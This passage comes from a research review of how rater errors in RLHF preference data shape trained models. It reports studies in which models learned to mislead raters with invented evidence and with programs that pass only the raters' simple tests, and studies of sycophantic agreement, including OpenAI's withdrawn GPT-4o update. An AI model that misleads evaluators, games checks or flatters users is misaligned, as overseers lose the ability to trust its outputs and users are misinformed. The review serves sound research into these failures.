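The researchers found factual errors roughly twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often. A reward learned from the crowdworkers' reports would therefore rate the assertive answers as more accurate, although they contain more errors. The results were similar for answers that misrepresent information in the request. Complex language did not hide factual errors in this way, but it hid repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of the complex answers and the crowdworkers in only 3.2%.

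The researchers' figures come from about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs. The researchers also knew which result they expected, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The gap between the two groups' figures is better evidence, since it grows from 5 points for cautious answers to 22 points for assertive ones. Cautious answers have fewer true errors, probably in part because they are shorter and contain fewer claims.

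A separate experiment tested how much such errors affect an overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and another rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score, using a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from the error marks and drops those that add little. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it by much less.

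This regression covers only the errors that other crowdworkers noticed. If they missed most factual errors here too, the average factual error probably lowered an output's rating by even less than the regression estimate.

Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This might be because good answers sound more assertive, but the added instructions provide some evidence that tone itself affects the score. Asking for an assertive answer slightly raised the ratings, and asking for a cautious one produced the lowest ratings. But the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would have lowered ratings regardless of tone.

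Asking raters about specific errors does not fully separate these judgements. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these irrelevant answers as less factual, although the facts in them were no less accurate and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgements. Raters who looked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that more closely matched the errors they reported, but this can't help with errors they miss.

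RLHF may make models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models in the study. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the comparison is weak because the models also differ in size, data and developer.

### Training a system on what convinces raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model becomes more misleading when training rewards it only for approval and nobody tells it to sound convincing.

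Their reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had determined which answer was right. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

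For programming, another model of the same size wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate raters. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The rule's results correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people and 0.49 between people and the full set of tests.

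Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. For 250 questions per task, they saw outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for a reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

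| Measure | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from chatbot comparisons | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

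The models' true accuracy hardly improved. The last two rows cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing its wrong outputs were. The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved wrong outputs about 60% more often after training.

In programming, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount. If the programs were correct as often as before, nearly all of the additional approvals were for incorrect programs. In the first reading run, wrong verdicts rose by much more than approval did, to over half of all verdicts, which suggests that raters also rejected more of the correct answers.

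The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading runs and for 90% of those who judged programs, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers of both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The researchers had removed applicants who were careless or who blindly agreed with the model, so less carefully chosen raters might do worse.

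The raters' written comments show how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model's arguments often shifted from one answer to the other, or used invented evidence that had little to do with the question. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, made-up statistics convinced a rater that a wrong answer was right. Wrong programs were also harder to read after training, so raters relied more on tests, and the programs often passed all the tests that raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test that a rater tried.

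Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved grew far less. This supports the view that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the original effect. The pattern fits deceptive inflation, in which a policy gains approval because raters overestimate its performance. The covariance account of amplification also predicts it whenever convincing wrong answers are among the highest-scoring answers.

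The same study gives reason for caution about penalties that depend on a detector. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and a probe of its internal activations identified those programs almost perfectly. But a similar probe did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment.

### What the reward models could not see

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and published their findings on the forum LessWrong as *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025). They found that both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't identify the right answer and can only respond to how plausible the argument sounds.

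The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut each passage off near the beginning. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and estimated that 86 to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, either A or B. It could still earn a higher reward by arguing better for whichever answer it gave.

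They then repeated the run that used chatbot comparisons with three changes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the passages contributed, but unlike in the original set-up, it did not fall as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original fall entirely to the missing text, but the text was missing in this run too, so the change of model or prompts must also have played a part. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still consistent with Wen and colleagues' main claim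 that training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because realistic human evaluation involves limited information and shortened text. The first author added that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions these choices and that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument.

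The reply is partly convincing. A person with three minutes can't read a long passage, so a reward learned from their verdicts will depend heavily on how plausible an answer seems. But the person can still look up a quotation, whereas these reward models couldn't check anything against the text. The reply also doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model answering the question. A developer who wanted correct answers wouldn't hide it, and doing so removed the model's main way of earning approval through correct answers.

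The programming experiment has a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. But most descriptions were complete and the reward came from running real tests, so the programming result is better evidence that optimising for a rater's habits can produce errors that the rater misses.

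Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any of the experiments with people. Their critique does not affect the finding that raters approved more wrong outputs after training, but it undermines the claim that this happened under standard RLHF, at least for the reading task. They conclude that the reported effects are probably much larger than an ordinary set-up would produce. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

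### Judging a system that is usually right

Other experiments give human judges a single AI adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than in a debate. When people served as advisers instead, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

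A judge who always trusts such an adviser is right only half the time. Real systems are right more often, which gives people a good reason to trust them and makes the remaining errors harder to catch. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, studies this situation. Its participants were told that the system is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. A reanalysis of the transcripts casts doubt on this explanation for general knowledge questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was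 repeated with a stronger model.

People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions, and the model is right 60% of the time, both on those questions and on the others. The person scores 47.5% alone by guessing on the rest, and 72% by using the model's answers instead of guessing, without finding any flaw in the model's reasoning. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

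The message counts are only indirect evidence, because people may talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear in a second task, which used long stories that people had no time to finish. Prior knowledge would not have helped there, so the explanation is plausible for the knowledge questions but does not explain all of the original result.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could talk to a language model, and half first read arguments a model had written for both possible answers.

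| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% |
| People with a language model | 69% |
| People with a language model and arguments for both answers | 73% |

People who saw only the conversation did significantly worse than the model alone, while those who also read the arguments did about as well as the model. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but had no clear benefit across all questions.

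A rater who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time will be 75% accurate, which is difficult to beat. A rater who rejects 10% of the model's correct answers loses 7.5 points of accuracy and has to catch 30% of its wrong answers to make up for the loss. For preference learning, however, overall accuracy may be the wrong goal, because labels from a rater who always agrees contain no information about which of the model's answers are wrong. The arguments for both sides could therefore improve a reward model even if they left the raters' overall accuracy unchanged, but the researchers did not train one to test this.

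### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

In the main experiment, people had more time and could consult outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on the same four subjects. For each question, they stated how likely each possible answer was, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and stated their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

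The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with guidance did significantly worse among the first 67 participants, but not among the remaining 39. Both groups were more accurate than in their first estimates, but neither did better than GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time.

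After researching online, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence increased less when GPT-4 was wrong, so they did distinguish between right and wrong answers to some extent. The guidance made them worse at this, because it reduced the increase in confidence when GPT-4 was right but not when it was wrong.

Many participants treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One, who had accepted a wrong answer to a question about hearsay, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Domain experts later looked at the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong. They thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

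Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Suppose a person is 75% sure of an answer, and research turns up contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person who finds no contrary evidence should become about 83% sure, while a person who finds some should drop to 27%. The average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 60%, but in the experiment it rose.

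Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The participants may also have overestimated how likely their research was to uncover a mistake. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before researching the question. Comparison with a group that researched the same questions without seeing the answer would show how much of the confidence came from the answer and how much from misleading sources. Twelve wrong answers are also a small sample, and online sources might also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

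The researchers limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tested and do not extend it to debates with several rounds. However, they say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with plain advice from a leading model that chooses which answer to defend.

### From the rater's error to the trained system

None of these studies traces a rater's error through to a trained system. Only Wen and colleagues trained models, and the rewards came either from a rule that imitated raters or from reward models that were not given the passage.

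A more complete experiment would collect comparisons from ordinary raters and have experts verify the same pairs without a time limit. Researchers could then fit a reward model to each set of labels, train the same starting policy with each model, and compare the accuracy of the resulting policies. They could train a third policy in the same way after adding random errors to the verified labels at the raters' error rate. Any difference between this policy and the one trained on the raters' labels would show the effect of the errors' direction, separately from their number.

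Raters would probably make fewer mistakes with more time, especially when they have three minutes for a passage that takes most people over ten minutes to read. Their mistakes might still be as one-sided, since 20 minutes of research left people more confident in wrong answers. Expertise could help more. The people who judged answers on law and surgery were mostly not lawyers or surgeons, and Wen and colleagues say they did not study how their results would change with more capable raters.

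The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions of this difficulty. Raters of current models would see fewer wrong answers, but they would also find it harder to be more accurate than a rater who always agrees with the model. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who catches every mistake but also rejects one in ten correct answers will be less accurate than one who always agrees.

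## Studies of collected preference data and deployed assistants

Researchers can also study comparisons that developers have already collected. These come from the kind of raters and outputs that real reward models learn from, and there are enough of them to detect small tendencies. If researchers record properties of each answer, such as its length or tone, they can find out which ones predict a rater's choice. But the data usually lack an independent check of whether the answers are correct, so researchers can't tell whether raters who choose longer answers overvalue length or are picking better answers.

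### Agreement with the user

An early analysis of this kind, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 properties, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A property counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted a weight to each property:

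log-odds of preferring the first answer = sum over properties of weight · (+1, 0 or −1)

The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single property moved the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

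Because truthfulness was one of the properties in the regression, the weight on agreement is meant to show how much agreement matters between equally truthful answers. It does so only if the truthfulness labels are accurate, and those labels were GPT-4's judgements. Suppose that raters care only about the truth and pick the true answer 60% of the time. One answer in each pair agrees with the user, who is right 80% of the time, and GPT-4 identifies the true answer 80% of the time, whether or not the user is right. The regression then gives agreement and truthfulness the same weight, and each alone raises the chance that an answer is preferred from 50% to 54%. Agreement gets this weight because GPT-4 is sometimes wrong, so the user's view provides further evidence of which answer is true. The regression can also give agreement too little weight. If GPT-4 shares the users' misconceptions, it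 labels answers that agree with them as truthful, and the regression attributes some of the effect of agreement to truthfulness.

To test the reward model used to train Claude 2 on cases with known answers, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared the model's scores for a correction and for a persuasive endorsement selected from 4,096 attempts. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but this may only show that the model rewards explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher. On the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, however, the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

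Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also usually preferred the explained correction, but they were less reliable on the harder misconceptions. They had not written the prompts, so they did not make these errors out of a wish to hear their own opinions confirmed. The test is deliberately severe because it uses the most persuasive of thousands of endorsements, a selection that ordinary systems don't make. The researchers also warn that a few of the statements they treated as misconceptions may be true.

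The same study tested five AI assistants, all trained with human feedback. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Raters' choices are unlikely to be the only cause, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before the reinforcement learning stage of its training. That stage made the model more likely to repeat a user's mistaken claim about who wrote a poem. Using the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from a different model made this mistake less common. Under the covariance formula, the effect can reverse in this way when the starting policies differ.

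### Whether the user was right

Agreeing with a user is an error only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge the validity of each user's claim and how strongly each answer endorsed it. Across three datasets, they measured how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

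| User's claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in hh-rlhf comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. On Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement is strongest in answers to invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

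Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas the hh-rlhf crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests. The results for invalid moral claims therefore fit the author-coupling conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, that people favour agreement more when they hold the belief in question. They don't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. The validity labels also have limits. The grading model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of the majority of human reviewers on 92% of 299 examples, but moral claims have no factual record against which to check either the model's verdicts or the reviewers'.

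Raters who favour agreement only when appropriate can still produce a biased reward. Suppose 80% of users' claims are valid and raters favour agreement with them by 14 points, while the other 20% are invalid and raters disfavour agreement by 2 points. Over the whole dataset, raters favour agreement by about 11 points. A reward model that detects agreement but can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would learn to reward agreement everywhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the data.

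### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation lets users check an answer, but it also makes the answer look reliable to users who don't check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who asked their own questions and chose between answers from two unnamed models that search the web. The researchers added properties of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model and found that users favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.33) and answers with more citations (0.21).

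For about 800 conversations, a language model then read the cited pages and judged whether they supported the claims attached to them.

| Relation of the cited page to the claim | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant to it | 0.27 |
| Contradicts it | Not significant |

Citations to irrelevant pages predicted preference almost as well as citations to supporting pages. If users had been checking the pages, the coefficient for supporting citations should have been clearly larger. A user who sees only that a link is present is like the rater with the incomplete log. The analysis does not show whether users notice contradictions, because the lack of a significant effect for citations to contradicting pages could also be due to too little data.

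Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Users may prefer answers with many citations because those answers are more thorough, rather than because of the citations themselves. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the text the same and replacing some links with irrelevant ones. The researchers also don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Three experts who reviewed 100 of the votes agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, but many questions had no single right answer.

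### Value judgements that change with the wording

Some preference data record value judgements, such as how harmful a request is, for which nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers can still check whether a rater gives the same verdict twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this for PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales that run up to 100.

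One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When the same rater scored two PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

Random inconsistency of this kind would average out over many raters, but in PluriHarms, raters with below-average inconsistency scored prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the others did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract also presents the shift of over 13 points as a result of removing raters, but in the analysis it is the gap between the two groups. If the groups were equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by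 about 6.6 points.

The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. A rater who gives nearly every prompt at least 90 can rarely rate two similar prompts 15 points apart, however little thought went into the ratings, while a rater who uses the middle of the scale has room to do so. Strict raters could therefore seem more consistent without having more settled views.

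Even if the strict raters have more settled views, this doesn't make the lenient ones wrong. The changed verdict on the reactor request shows that at least one of the two ratings was not a stable judgement, but it is not a factual error like approving a false proof. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters may remove noise, but also gives more influence to people who consider more things harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

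Ratings might also shift with the rater's working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to test this, but the test has not yet been run. The paper treats the recorded preference as an average over raters' states when they judged, so a common state that pushes judgements in one direction shifts the average.

Suppose that raters under strain choose the more soothing of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and that half of all labels come from raters under strain. The soothing answer then wins 55% of comparisons, and the fitted reward places it 0.2 points higher. This would happen even if each rater's strain were unrelated to everyone else's. If strain affects many raters at once, the labels also contain less independent evidence than they seem to.

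Ordinary preference data cannot reveal such an effect because they rarely record how long a rater had been working or what the rater had read beforehand, and they don't always identify the rater. Most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, so the proposal also needs evidence that strain affects people who compare chatbot answers. The proposal makes five testable predictions, but only developers could check some of them because the tests require private data.

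### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too agreeable. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

In its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

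This could happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose the main reward gives an agreeable answer 0.5 points less than a frank one, while the feedback reward gives it 1 point more. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. If that share falls to 60%, the agreeable answer scores 0.1 points higher.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed. It reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but says it has no evidence of a general effect. Measuring the contribution of the thumbs data would require training the same model with and without that reward while keeping everything else fixed, and OpenAI does not describe such a comparison.

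Later evidence suggests that an assistant's memory of its user may contribute to inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. A developer whose assistant agrees too much therefore can't assume that the learned reward is the cause.

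The account is clearer about why OpenAI did not stop the release. The results of the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. User approval had been part of the training reward, so approval from more users was a weak check on that reward.

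### Replacing human raters with language models

Developers already use language models as raters. The reward model behind Claude 2 was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. An AI rater can read a whole passage in seconds and compare every citation with its source, as the model that checked the Search Arena answers did. It should therefore avoid some of the errors people make for lack of time. However, different models may make the same mistakes.

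Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

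In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random choice is a weak baseline for this figure, because some wrong options tempt almost anyone, but the result still matters for a developer who treats agreement between models as confirmation that an answer is right. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

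Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The k judges count as k votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one vote if their errors are identical. When nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would never bring the total above 2.6.

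*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar figures for judges of preference pairs, as does *SynthAVE* (2026) for judges of labels for online shopping.

| Study | AI judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |

Varying the judges in a panel reduces their shared errors only partly. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A panel can still help, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. In Kohli's study, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, but a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the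 time.

Kohli's measure gives between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, which suggests that people's errors are more varied than models' errors. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If most people misjudge an item in the same way, their shared mistake counts as correct, and models that judge it properly appear to share an error.

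The instructions given to AI raters can also create a shared bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because judges applying them seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The request did not mention agreement, but the model's rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model under each set of rules, and under opposite rules for comparison. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the rules that promoted the values and 36.9% under the opposite ones, a gap of 3 points, compared with 0.3 at step 10. For 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions, so the experiment shows that such rules can cause sycophancy but not that they usually do.

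An AI rater may also share errors with the system it is training. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another's answers, it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company. In training, such a rater would reward the mistakes it shares with the system.

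Replacing people with models could therefore remove the preference for unsupported citations but introduce a preference for mistakes that most models make. Verifying the pairs on which human and AI raters disagree could help developers find both kinds of error. Agreement among AI raters alone is a poor reason to skip verification. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they contradicted the human majority 9% of the time, which independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have done.
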